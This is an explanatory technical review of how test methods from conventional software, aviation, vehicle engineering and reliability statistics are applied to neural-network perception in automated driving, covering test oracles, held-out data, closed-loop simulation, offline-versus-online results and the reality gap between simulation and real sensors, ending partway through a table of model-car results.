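# Testing methods from other fields applied to machine-learning perception in automated driving

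## What a perception test consists of

In an automated vehicle, the perception function uses software to turn raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. This description is typically a list of road users, each with a position, a size, a speed and a class such as "car" or "cyclist". A planning function then uses the list to choose a path and a speed.

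Most perception functions today rely on deep neural networks (DNNs), layered models that learn from data. Engineers supply many labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels, so nobody has to write rules for what a cyclist looks like. This works better than hand-written vision software, but testers no longer have a complete specification of correct behaviour, which ordinary testing starts from. Engineers have therefore borrowed test methods from conventional software, aviation, vehicle engineering, hardware dependability and reliability statistics.

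### A camera, a network and a crossing

*Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) describes a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at an urban junction. Gauerhof developed the example with colleagues from the supplier Bosch and the University of York. A camera above the rear-view mirror delivers 30 images a second, each 1280 by 960 pixels. A neural network takes one image at a time and returns a bounding box, or rectangle, around each pedestrian it detects.

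The requirements follow from the driving task. When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the function must identify the pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it. It must place each of them within 50 cm of the true position. And it must not miss anyone in more than one frame out of five, a tolerance that the next component in the chain makes possible, since it ignores changes that last a single frame. The 50 m comes from comfortable braking on a damp road, with a loss of roughly 20 km/h per second from a speed of 60 km/h. (Constant braking at that rate takes only about 25 m, so the figure carries a generous margin, whether or not anyone intended it.)

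All this applies within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light and traffic that the makers intend the driving system to handle. Here the ODD is UK roads in daylight and variable weather. Outside it, the car must revert to a fail-safe or manual mode.

A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when no box appears for a real pedestrian, and the car may then fail to stop. A false detection, or false positive, is a box where nobody stands. Engineers also call this a ghost object. The car may brake hard for it and be hit by the car behind. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats both errors as uncertainty about existence. It adds uncertainty about state, such as a speed estimate that is too low for a road user, and uncertainty about class, such as a pedestrian listed as a cyclist.

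### The four parts

A test of this network needs inputs, an environment in which the system runs, an oracle and an adequacy criterion.

The inputs are images, or the traffic situations that produce them. Engineers can record inputs on the road, alter existing recordings or generate inputs by computer.

The environment is everything that surrounds the system under test while it runs. That system may be the network alone, the whole perception function or the vehicle. *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, a 2021 review by Gauerhof, Abrecht and four colleagues at Bosch, describes four test arrangements. The smallest feeds stored images straight into the network. A larger one includes the physical camera. In another, a simulator renders the images from a description of a scene. The largest includes sensing, planning and the motion of the vehicle together.

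That last arrangement requires a closed-loop (online) test, in which the vehicle's actions change what its sensors record next. If the network detects a pedestrian late, the vehicle brakes late and the pedestrian is closer in the next image. The smaller arrangements are normally used in open-loop (offline) tests, which run on fixed inputs. In a recording, for example, frame 41 is the same whether or not the network detects the pedestrian in frame 40.

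The oracle is whatever determines whether the output for an input is correct. With recorded images, it usually compares the output with ground truth, the reference description of the scene, which here consists of boxes drawn by human annotators.

An adequacy criterion is a rule for measuring how thorough a set of tests is as a whole, which helps testers decide when to stop testing. For conventional software, a common criterion is the share of the program's branches that the tests have run.

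Hoss and colleagues divide a test a little differently, using a taxonomy from Stellet and colleagues. In this taxonomy, a test evaluates a criterion (a statement about the system, such as that it rarely misses pedestrians at 50 m) using a metric (the number that expresses the statement, such as the share of frames with a miss), under a scenario and against a reference (knowledge of the ideal result). The scenario corresponds to the inputs in the earlier division, and the reference, metric and criterion together make up the oracle. The environment has no separate axis, but Hoss and colleagues concentrate on open-loop tests anyway. They discuss adequacy under scenarios, as the question of whether a catalogue of scenarios covers the ODD.

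### What counts as a miss

Ground truth alone does not settle whether the network has missed someone. The oracle also has to pair the network's boxes with the reference boxes, and for that it needs a measure of closeness and a cut-off. One common measure is the distance between the centres of the boxes, with a cut-off such as 2 m. Another is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

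IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

with a cut-off such as 0.5.

Suppose a pedestrian's reference box corresponds to a width of 60 cm on the road, and the network draws a box of the same size 30 cm to one side. The overlap is half a box and the union is one and a half, so the IoU is one third. The oracle records a missed pedestrian and a false detection beside her under the 0.5 cut-off, but a correct detection under the 2 m cut-off. The 50 cm requirement from the crossing would also accept this detection, but it would reject an error of 1.5 m, which the 2 m cut-off accepts. So neither customary cut-off tests whether the requirement is met.

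Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, lists more than a dozen choices involved in defining a test oracle (the abbreviations stand for true positives, false positives and false negatives). If a drone overhead supplies the reference data, it may record a cyclist whom a truck hides from the car, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as a false negative. If the network boxes only the rear end of a truck, the box may not be matched to the reference truck, which can produce both a false negative and a false positive, although the rear end is what matters to the car behind. Testers often exclude people far from the road, but an excluded pedestrian may be running towards the junction. Hoss recommends that testers disclose these choices, because readers can't compare two sets of test results without knowing them. Disclosure doesn't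 settle which choices are right for safety.

### The held-out data set

In the standard machine-learning test, developers train a network on one part of a labelled data set and compute an average score on the held-out part. For detection, the usual score is mean average precision. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that receive a box. Including less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number for each class of object, and mean average precision is the average of those numbers over the classes. In terms of the four parts, the inputs are a sample of recordings, the environment is open-loop, the oracle consists of labels and a matching rule, and the adequacy criterion, if there is one, is the size of the set.

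Public benchmarks such as KITTI and nuScenes work in much this way. Hoss and colleagues observe that a new algorithm typically passes if it ranks above its predecessors. This criterion suits a competition between designs, but the winner may still not be good enough for the crossing, and a design with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the requirements that matter there.

Rare conditions have little effect on an average. Suppose a held-out set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom stand against low sun on a wet road. If the network finds 95% of the other 9,900 but only 50 of these 100, its overall recall is 94.55%. If it missed all 100, recall would be 94.05%, and few developers would investigate a difference that small. When a good average masks a weak subgroup, researchers call it hidden stratification. The subgroup could also be children, or people half behind a parked van.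 To find it, a tester needs images labelled with those attributes, and public data sets typically lack such labels.

Two results count against reading a benchmark rank as a measure of safety, although neither concerns actual accidents. Gauerhof and her Bosch colleagues cite work on stereo vision in which algorithms with better average performance did not necessarily perform better on specific hazards such as reflective or transparent surfaces. Hoss and colleagues report that the ranking of entries in the nuScenes detection challenge would change significantly under a metric that measures how far perception errors alter the car's planned motion.

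A tester could collect more data until there are enough images of rare conditions to affect the overall result, but labelling them is slow. Detailed pixel-level labelling for Cityscapes, a data set of street scenes, took more than an hour and a half per image on average. At that rate, one annotator would need most of a working year to label a thousand images. Boxes are quicker to draw than pixel maps, but annotators make mistakes with both, and a wrong label in a test set makes the test oracle wrong. The number of images needed to bound a small failure rate is a question for reliability statistics.

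More data from the same source would not cover conditions that the source lacks. Gauerhof's pedestrian network was trained on JAAD, a public collection of 346 video clips with about 82,000 images. The clips come from North America, Germany and Ukraine, but the ODD is the UK. A held-out part of JAAD therefore contains no British crossings or left-hand traffic, and even a perfect score on it would leave those conditions untested.

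The Bosch paper still keeps the held-out set as a minimum. This set is the baseline in a scheme of eight test sets and the only one not assigned a safety concern. Each of the other seven pairs particular inputs with a particular oracle. One contains images with known visual hazards, another contains slightly altered images, and another consists of video sequences in which a detected person should not vanish from one frame to the next.

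### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A tester can look up the correct output of a conventional engine controller in its specification, but has no comparable definition of "pedestrian" to look up. As Hoss and colleagues explain, necessary or sufficient conditions capture the concept only in part. A rule about upright figures on two legs leaves out a person in a wheelchair, and a rule loose enough to include everyone will probably include statues and advertising posters too. In practice, the training images specify the concept by example instead. This is hard to reconcile with ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, which implicitly assumes a full specification.

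Gaps in the specification also pass into the data. Gauerhof gives the example of firefighters. If the specification omits them, the data set may lack them too, and the network may then fail to recognise them. A test set that the same team built from the same specification could easily have the same gap.

Without a specification, the tester faces the oracle problem: for most possible inputs, there is no general procedure a machine could run to get the right answer. A label solves this for only one image. "A person should be detected" is clear enough to a human reader, but a program needs a rule for whether it covers somebody 200 m away or somebody hidden behind a van except for a forearm. Partial specifications, such as the 50 m requirement, are still possible, and several of the borrowed methods depend on them.

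The size of the input space is a separate difficulty. Software testers usually divide a large input space into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that the program should treat alike, and test a few inputs from each. A colour image from the camera above has about 3.7 million values, each with 256 levels in the usual format, so the number of possible images has close to nine million digits. Nearly all of those images are noise, and nobody knows how to divide the rest into useful classes by pixel values, except among images very close to a given one. Testers can instead divide the world that the images show, by type of road, weather, clothing and so on. That requires a reliable link from the description to the image, and the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of properties.

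Testers can learn little about a network from its code. Branch coverage is informative for hand-written software because the program text contains the decisions, so a branch that no test has entered may hide a fault. A network's program consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which run in the same order whether the image shows an empty street or a crowd, so a single image can execute nearly all of it. The weights distinguish a good network from a dangerous one, and ordinary code coverage does not measure them. For the same reason, an engineer cannot trace a requirement such as the 50 cm tolerance to particular lines of code and inspect them.

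### The borrowed methods

Each method in the table supplies some of the four parts, and the tester has to find the others elsewhere.

| Method | Field of origin | Part of the test it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: software generates the scene, the sensor data or both | Vehicle engineering | Environment and inputs; also ground truth for the oracle |
| Metamorphic testing: compare the outputs for two or more related inputs | Conventional software | Oracle, together with the related inputs |
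| Differential testing: compare several implementations on one input | Conventional software | Oracle |
| Structural coverage: measure how much of the system's interior the tests exercise | Conventional software, including aviation software | Adequacy criterion |
| Combinatorial coverage: measure which combinations of conditions the tests contain | Conventional software | Adequacy criterion; also a way to choose inputs |
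| Fault injection: corrupt sensor data, hardware or stored weights on purpose | Hardware dependability | Inputs and environment |
| Mutation testing: alter the system slightly and check whether any test then fails | Conventional software | Adequacy criterion |
| Search for failures: let an optimiser choose the next scenario | Aviation and control engineering | Inputs |
| Estimation of failure rates: infer a bound from test results | Reliability statistics | Adequacy criterion |

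## Testing in simulation

Car makers adopted simulation from aviation. In the 1930s, air forces began to train pilots in the Link Trainer, a mock cockpit that tilted in response to the controls. Aircraft makers later connected real flight-control computers to a simulated aircraft, so that a software error could not destroy a real one. Car makers used the same arrangement for electronic brakes and engines. A computer calculates the wheel speeds, sends them to the brake controller as electrical signals and feeds the controller's commands back into the calculation.

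To test a perception network, a simulator has to compute a whole image at each step from a description of the scene, whereas a brake controller needs only a few numbers. Some simulated driving tests don't generate images. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four open-source driving systems by giving each one a ready-made description of the traffic around the car instead of sensor data. They found accidents and traffic violations, but such a test can't show whether a camera and a network would have produced the right description. Testing that requires the simulator to generate sensor data and the network to interpret them before the car acts.

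### A child at a junction

*Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving* (Bernhard, 2024) describes a complete test of this kind. The test connects YOLOv5, a widely used detection network, to an emergency-braking controller in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Its eight scenarios follow the adult-pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. The same steps work for a scenario in which a child runs out from behind a parked van at a junction.

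The test starts with a scenario description. Bernhard used a scheme from the German research project PEGASUS, in which a functional scenario describes who does what in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each variable, and a concrete scenario fixes the values. His variables include rain, fog, the position of the sun and the pedestrian's starting point, speed, appearance and gait. In the example with the child, the car drives straight through the junction at 36 km/h, the sun is low, and the child appears 20 m ahead.

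The simulator uses these values to build a three-dimensional scene with the road, buildings, van and child. A sensor model computes the image that the car's camera would record, and the simulator stores the child's true position alongside it. The network then receives the image and returns boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.

Next, Bernhard's driving function brakes with a force equal to the network's confidence if a box matches a real pedestrian, and otherwise holds the car's speed. A vehicle model calculates how far the car moves and how much it slows in one time step. The simulator also moves the child and renders the next image from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats.

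Simulating the whole loop shows whether missed detections lead to a collision. In an example with assumed numbers, the car processes 20 images a second, travels half a metre between images, and needs 6.25 m to stop under full braking at 8 m/s². If the network misses the child in the first ten images, the car travels 5 m before it brakes and stops almost 9 m short of her. If it misses her in the first thirty, only 5 m remain when the car starts braking, and it hits her at about 16 km/h.

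If the child appeared 5 m ahead, no detector could prevent the collision. Li and colleagues therefore admit only test cases that have at least one safe course of action. Without this rule, a tester would blame the network for collisions that were physically unavoidable.

The last step is the verdict. Bernhard calculates the time to collision (TTC) at every time step, from the distance d between the car's centre and the collision point and the car's speed v:

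TTC = (d − 2.5 m) / v

The 2.5 m allows for the size of the car, and after a collision the value is zero. He then takes the smallest value of the run and divides it by one plus the number of false detections in all its images:

adjusted TTC = min(TTC) / (1 + number of false detections)

A run fails if its score is 0.1 or less, so it can fail without a collision. For example, if the car always stays at least a second away from a collision but the network draws ten ghost boxes, the score is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the run fails. The simulated car never brakes for a ghost, however, because the controller checks each box against the pedestrian's true position. A real car has no such check, so this test can't reproduce the sudden braking that a ghost object might cause.

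Bernhard first chose the conditions at random, with 1,000 runs for each of the eight scenarios. Only 13 of the 8,000 runs failed. Six of these came from one scenario, in which the car turns right at a T-junction and a pedestrian crosses in front of it to board a waiting car. Each run took 25 to 35 seconds, so 1,000 runs took most of a working day. He then let algorithms choose the conditions.

### What is real in the loop

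Engineers name closed-loop tests after the part of the product that they connect to the simulation.

| Test type | What is real | What is simulated | What it can reveal about perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing from the final product; a prototype or simplified model stands in for it | Everything else | Whether the braking logic would tolerate late or missing detections |
| Software-in-the-loop | The trained network and the driving software, on an ordinary computer | Sensors, vehicle and surroundings | How the network's errors affect the drive |
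| Hardware-in-the-loop | The car's own computer as well, and sometimes its camera | Vehicle motion and surroundings | Processing delays, and changes in output on the car's own chip |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, on a test track or on rollers | Other road users and the sensor data that show them | The effect of real brakes, tyres and body movement |

The distinction between the first two types is less clear for neural networks. A brake controller may begin as a diagram and later become program code, but a trained network is much the same in the prototype and the product, at least until engineers compress it to fit the car's chip. Compression leaves the weights with fewer digits, so a detection that only just passed the confidence threshold may now fall below it. Tests on an office computer with the original weights would not show this.

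Running the network on real hardware also changes the timing. A software-in-the-loop simulator can stop its clock while the network computes, but real hardware has to keep up with the simulated traffic. At 36 km/h, a vehicle travels one metre during a delay of a tenth of a second.

A hardware test can include the camera by pointing it at a screen. This tests the real lens and image sensor, but no ordinary screen is as bright as a low sun. Engineers can instead feed computed images into the electronics behind the image sensor, but this leaves the optics untested. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the car drives across an empty area while a computer adds virtual objects, such as a child, to its sensor data, so nobody has to stand in front of the car. Hardware and vehicle tests run in real time and tie up scarce equipment, so engineers usually run large numbers of tests in software first. All the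 closed-loop perception experiments in the rest of this section are software-in-the-loop tests, except for one with a model car.

### How simulators produce sensor data

CARLA draws its images with Unreal Engine 4, a game engine. A game engine stores every object as a mesh of small surfaces with colours and textures, and computes how the mesh looks from the camera's position. It simplifies light and shadow so that it can do this many times a second. It usually delivers 8 bits per colour channel, which is enough for someone playing a game but too few to show much detail in both the glare and the dark side of a van in the same picture.

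Physically based rendering follows the paths of light through the scene and keeps a much wider range of brightness. A separate camera model can then add blur, colour fringes, noise and automatic exposure. Each image takes longer to render, so the method suits stored test sets better than closed-loop testing.

To simulate lidar, the simulator traces rays and records the distance to the first surface each one hits. More detailed models also calculate how strongly the surface reflects the pulse and how much of the pulse rain or fog scatters.

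All these methods require somebody to model the world by hand, so the test contains only what they thought of. Bernhard mentions raindrops on the lens and wild animals as things a simulator may lack. Neural rendering avoids some of the manual modelling by starting from a recorded drive. An optimiser adjusts a neural network, or a cloud of millions of small coloured blobs (Gaussian splatting), until it reproduces the recorded images. The software can then render the same street from positions where the camera never was. A tester can make the car brake earlier than it did in the recording, or remove a parked van. The street keeps its real clutter, but the images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, and the recorded lighting is hard to change.

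Generative world models do not need a stored scene. They learn from large amounts of driving video to generate the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, generates video for several cameras at once, and a user can set the weather, the time of day, the car's movement and the positions of other road users. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, presented a world model in 2026 that generates lidar data as well as camera images and accepts written instructions. These models can change more of a scene than the other methods can, but they do not guarantee an exact label. If a tester asks for a child beside the van and the model draws a vague shape half a metre away, the requested position is the wrong ground truth.

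### Labels, hazards and single factors

Labels for a modelled scene are exact and cost almost nothing, because the software that draws the child already has her position, even while the van hides her completely. The tester therefore still has to decide when failing to detect a hidden person starts to count as a miss, which is one of the choices on Hoss's checklist.

Simulation can also produce hazardous situations whenever they are needed. According to Bernhard, cyclists make up only 4% of the annotations in KITTI, with 1,627 in about 7,400 images. A simulator can generate enough additional cyclists in an afternoon, and it can run a thousand tests in which a child runs in front of the car.

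Perhaps the most useful property of simulation for finding causes is that the tester can change one factor at a time. Real drives recorded in fog and in sunshine also differ in traffic and light, and probably in the clothes people wear. In a simulator, the tester can repeat a run with a child in it and change only the fog. If the network then detects the child twenty images later, the fog caused the delay in the simulator, but this doesn't show whether the same fog would delay detection on a real road.

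A simulator can also produce a fixed set of images for an open-loop test, which takes fewer resources than a closed-loop test. Is the closed-loop test worth the extra resources?

### Offline and online results compared

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested two networks that steer a car directly from camera images, using 50 simulated scenarios both offline and online. The two tests gave different verdicts in 44% of the scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) used 90 scenarios and three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda.

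In the offline test, the simulator drove the car along the correct path and recorded the images. The network predicted a steering angle for each image, and the scenario counted as unacceptable if the average error reached 2.5°. In the online test, the network steered the car, and the run counted as unacceptable if the car strayed roughly a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

| Network | Unacceptable online, of 90 runs | Of these, also unacceptable offline | Runs with different verdicts |
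|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 | 60.0% |

Almost all the disagreements were runs that passed offline but failed online. Across the three networks, 150 of the 194 runs that passed offline failed once the network was steering. Of the 76 that failed offline, 74 also failed online. The other two were only just over the offline limit, and the road ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail online. The claim in the paper's abstract that large offline errors "always" led to violations is therefore slightly too strong.

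Online testing can reveal failures that offline testing misses, mainly because errors accumulate. In offline testing every image comes from the correct path, whereas in online testing a small steering error moves the car slightly to the left, for example, and the next image comes from there. Errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. Haq and colleagues describe a run in which the error stayed below 1° in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane.

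Part of the gap may come from the offline limit itself. Haq and colleagues calculated what steering error would take a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, and arrived at about 2.5°. That fits a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course, which would be one metre to the side after 22.5 m. But a constant steering error makes the car turn, so the deviation grows with the square of the time. If 2.5° is the angle of the front wheels and the wheelbase is 2.7 m, the car would be about 4 m off after the same 2.7 seconds. In that case, the limit was too high, and some offline tests that passed should have failed. Haq and colleagues note that halving the limit would change the counts but not the conclusion that offline testing is more optimistic than online testing.

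A study that averages over whole drives provides little evidence about the effect of a large error in a single image. At 30 km/h and 20 images a second, the car travels about 40 cm before the next image arrives, and a correct command can then bring it back on course. The requirements for the pedestrian crossing similarly allowed for errors in single images.

The effect of a detector's error depends heavily on when it happens. The ten missed images in the junction example do no harm when the child appears 20 m ahead. When she appears 9 m ahead, the car travels 5 m before it brakes and needs another 6.25 m to stop, so it hits her. Without the missed images, it could have stopped in time. The detector's score per image can be identical in both runs.

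Haq and colleagues also tried to predict when an offline test would be enough, so that testers could skip the time-consuming simulation runs. This took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No rule for predicting agreement was right more than 71% of the time. They could predict one kind of disagreement well. On curved roads, the offline and simulation verdicts for Autumn differed in about 95% of cases.

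These results come from three old and rather weak networks. They were entries in a public competition held by the online school Udacity in 2016 and had learned from video of sunny roads, while the test scenarios included rain, snow and fog. The car strayed too far in 224 of the 270 online runs. With a better network, far more scenarios would pass both tests, and the rate of disagreement could be quite different. The networks also send their steering angle straight to the wheels, whereas a detector's output normally goes through a tracking function, which can smooth over a brief miss or make a false detection last longer.

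In *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) replicated the comparison, added a small radio-controlled car, and reached a milder conclusion. They found that offline errors did correspond to online failures, both in simulation and on the physical car, when the labels were accurate and they looked at the images just before a failure. This suggests that averaging over a whole drive hid some of the warning signs. Testers still have to run the closed loop to find out where the failure occurs.

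There is good reason to stop and repair a network that fails an offline test, and to go on to closed-loop testing once it passes.

### Runs that do not repeat

Testing the effect of one factor requires everything else to stay the same between runs, which simulators do not always ensure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) cites work by Amini and colleagues, who found that simulated driving tests are quite often flaky, meaning that the same test passes on one run and fails on the next. Timing is a likely cause. If the simulator and the driving software run side by side, a busy processor may deliver an image one step late, and the car then brakes or steers from a slightly different position. In a closed loop, that difference affects every later image.

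In preliminary trials, Sorokin and colleagues tested every combination of network and simulator ten times on each of 16 roads. No run failed, and the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane varied by less than 0.7 m, which they considered low. However, their limit for a failure was 2.2 m, so on a harder road where the car typically reaches 1.9 m, variation of that size could determine whether a run passes or fails.

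When results vary between runs, a tester can run each scenario several times and report how often it fails, instead of a single pass or fail. This takes several times as much computation and doesn't address errors that a simulator makes in the same way every time.

### Several simulators at once

Those errors show up when a tester runs the same scenario in another simulator. In an example from Sorokin and colleagues, a lane-keeping network drives along a 70 m two-lane road with three bends. It stays in its lane in the Udacity simulator but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG. The three programs draw the road differently, and BeamNG also models the car body as deformable, while the other two model it as rigid. The results don't show which simulator represents the road correctly.

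MultiSim is an ensemble method that searches for failures by running every candidate road in two simulators and favouring roads on which the car does badly in both. A sample of the failures was then run five times in a third simulator, and a failure counted as valid only if the car failed every time. The experiment covered three lane-keeping networks and took about 1,395 hours of computing.

On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. This comparison favours MultiSim, because its failures had already occurred in two of the three simulators, while those from a single simulator had to recur in both of the others. A fairer comparison is with digital siblings, an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then merges the results. Of its failures, 65% were valid, only slightly below MultiSim's share, but MultiSim found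 up to 3.4 times as many valid failures.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. BeamNG and Donkey together reached 99% and 98% for two of the networks but only 25% for the third, where they were the worst pair. A tester with a new network would not know which pair to choose.

A failure is "valid" here if another simulator reproduced it; nobody drove these roads with a real car. All three simulators showed the same plain scene, an asphalt road on green grass in sunshine, and the networks had trained on images from the simulators. Comparing the simulators cannot reveal an error they all share. The method can also discard real failures. On the road with three bends, it would give less priority to a failure that occurred in two simulators but not the third, even though the third may be wrong.

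An ensemble of simulators would be harder to set up for the child at the junction. The lane-keeping tests needed only a road that looked much the same in each simulator, but a pedestrian test needs a matching child, van and low sun. If the children differ, the tester can't tell whether different results come from the simulators themselves or from a detail such as the child's coat.

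## Whether simulated results hold for real sensors

Comparing simulators shows where they disagree, but a tester needs real recordings or a real drive to find out which is right. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated or synthetic representation and its real counterpart. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways it can make a test verdict unreliable.

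A simulated test can give testers false confidence by passing when the real system would fail. Suppose the simulated child runs out from behind the van in a bright coat, evenly lit, in front of a clean grey wall. The network detects her at once and the car stops. On the real street, her coat is dark, the wall is in shadow, and the network detects her a second too late. A simulator can also raise a false alarm. If it draws the van's shadow with a jagged edge that no real camera would record, the network might fail to detect the child against it, and the simulated car would hit her. Engineers may then spend weeks on a fault that exists only in the simulator.

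False confidence is usually the worse error, because the fault reaches the road. A stricter pass mark in the simulator reduces false confidence but causes more false alarms.

### Where the simulated scene differs

The colours, textures and light in a rendered street differ slightly from those in a photograph, and a network trained on photographs may react to differences that a person would ignore.

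A modelled street may lack the scaffolding, litter, half-erased lane markings and posters of a real one. Testing in such sparse scenes tends to create false confidence because it cannot reveal the errors these details can cause, such as a ghost detection triggered by a poster.

Sensor physics concerns how a sensor turns light or laser pulses into data. A fast cyclist blurs while the camera's shutter is open, a dark coat returns few lidar pulses, and spray behind a truck returns pulses that look like an object. Engineers can study some of these effects without driving by putting a real sensor in a chamber with artificial rain or fog and comparing its data with the sensor model's output.

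Finally, the people and vehicles in a scene may behave unrealistically. A simulated child may cross at constant speed, whereas a real child might hesitate or turn back. Each image can look realistic even if the movement across the sequence is wrong, which affects any tracking function that predicts an object's next position from earlier ones.

A closed-loop test adds errors in the simulated brakes, tyres and steering. Fixing one of these differences doesn't fix the others, so describing a simulator as "realistic" is of little use unless the tester specifies in which respect.

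### Five levels of agreement

A tester can compare simulation with reality by comparing images, internal features, outputs, test verdicts or the evidence behind an output. For example, the tester might have a photograph taken from a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and a synthetic image of the same scene from the same camera position. The numbers in this example are invented.

**Images.** The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average difference in brightness between corresponding pixels:

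MAE = (1/n) Σ |x_real − x_syn|

If four pixels have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the photograph and 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 in the synthetic image, the error is 0.05. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows:

SSIM = [(2 μ_r μ_s + c₁)(2 σ_rs + c₂)] / [(μ_r² + μ_s² + c₁)(σ_r² + σ_s² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean of a window, σ² is its variance and σ_rs is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The four pixels score about 0.94 without the constants.

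**Internal features.** The tester feeds both images to the same network and reads the values in one of its middle layers. A common measure is the cosine distance between the two lists of values:

distance = 1 − (f_r · f_s) / (|f_r| |f_s|)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

A tester can compare a detector's outputs by calculating the intersection over union (IoU) of its box in the photograph and its box in the synthetic image. If both boxes are 60 pixels wide and equally tall, and one lies 6 pixels to the side of the other, the IoU is 54/66, or 0.82. This comparison needs no label because both boxes come from the same network, but it doesn't show whether either box is correct. If the network misses the pedestrian in both images, the outputs agree perfectly, and the simulator has reproduced a fault that also occurs with the real image.

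**Test verdicts.** The tester applies the same pass rule to a simulated run and its real counterpart. One pair yields only "same" or "different", so this level needs many pairs. From them the tester can calculate

precision = failures in both / all simulated failures

recall = failures in both / all real failures

Low precision means many false alarms. Low recall means that the simulation missed many real failures.

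**Decisive evidence.** The remaining comparison is between the parts of each image that determined the output. One procedure changes the pixels as little as possible until the output shifts by a set amount, and records where the changes fell. The tester does this for both images and compares the resulting maps, M, over m regions:

D = (1/m) Σ (M_real − M_syn)²

Suppose the regions are the pedestrian's upper body, her legs, the crossing's stripes and the background. Their values are 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.00 in the photograph, and 0.01, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.01 in the synthetic image, so D is 0.00075. That number means little by itself, but the maps show that the pedestrian mattered most in the photograph and the stripes mattered most in the synthetic image.

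This pair is good on every other measure. But if the tester moves the synthetic pedestrian ten metres away from the stripes, the network may fail to detect her, although it would probably still detect her in a photograph. Agreement on the original pair does not reveal this possible difference.

### What researchers have measured

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues searched a database of scientific literature in May 2026, found 4,195 publications and kept 235 studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. Of these, 179 (76%) propose a way to reduce the gap, and the other 56 only measure it.

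Perception alone was the subject of 84 studies, more than any other single aspect of the gap between simulation and reality. Including studies that covered several topics, 105 dealt with perception: 56 with cameras, 23 with lidar, 10 with radar and 16 with combinations of sensors. Although cameras were studied most, only 6 of the 28 studies that model the physics of a sensor concern the camera by itself, while 14 concern lidar. Work on cameras has leaned towards learned image generators, which can improve how an image looks without representing the effects of the lens and image sensor. Twelve studies covered realistic pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, compared with 50 that covered realistic traffic.

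Nearly all the studies (94%) report some kind of evaluation, but often only of sensor data or perception. Measures of these, usually detection accuracy or average precision, appear in 107 studies. Safety outcomes such as collisions appear in 34, and rates of passes, failures or driver interventions in 8. Of the 103 studies that propose a remedy for the gap between simulation and reality without also measuring it, 45 compared simulation directly with reality and 15 reported no substantive evaluation.

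Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the measures into four families: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies report measures from more than one family, nine from three or more, and three from all four. Even a study that covers several families may not show that a difference in the images changed the car's behaviour and that this change then altered the verdict. The mapping does not show how many studies established both links.

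Studies often compare simulated results with a stored data set of real recordings. Of the 184 studies whose method included perception, 73 used existing recordings as a reference. Thirty of the studies on cameras reported no physical equipment. Stored recordings are enough for comparing detections image by image, but not for checking the verdicts of closed-loop tests.

These counts describe publications, so they cannot be used to judge which remedy works best. The search also left out industrial reports and anything without verifiable peer review. Car makers may have better paired data than appears in the literature, but outsiders cannot check it. Even among the published studies, 80% released no code, data or other material.

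### A model car in four arrangements

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined the process from sensor data to test verdict on the Donkey Car, a small indoor vehicle. They tested two driving systems. One is a neural network, trained on about 180,000 real examples, that steers directly from camera images. The other uses a fixed procedure to group lidar points into obstacles and passes their positions to a planner.

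Each system drove around two obstacles on an easy course, on a harder course with the obstacles in or just after a bend, and in an unfamiliar room. The experiment included real drives, pure simulation and two mixed arrangements. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the simulator supplied all the sensor data. In the mixed-reality test, the system received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. Software drew the obstacle over the real camera picture, and for lidar it kept the shorter of the real and virtual distances at each point.

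A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and course | Real drive | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
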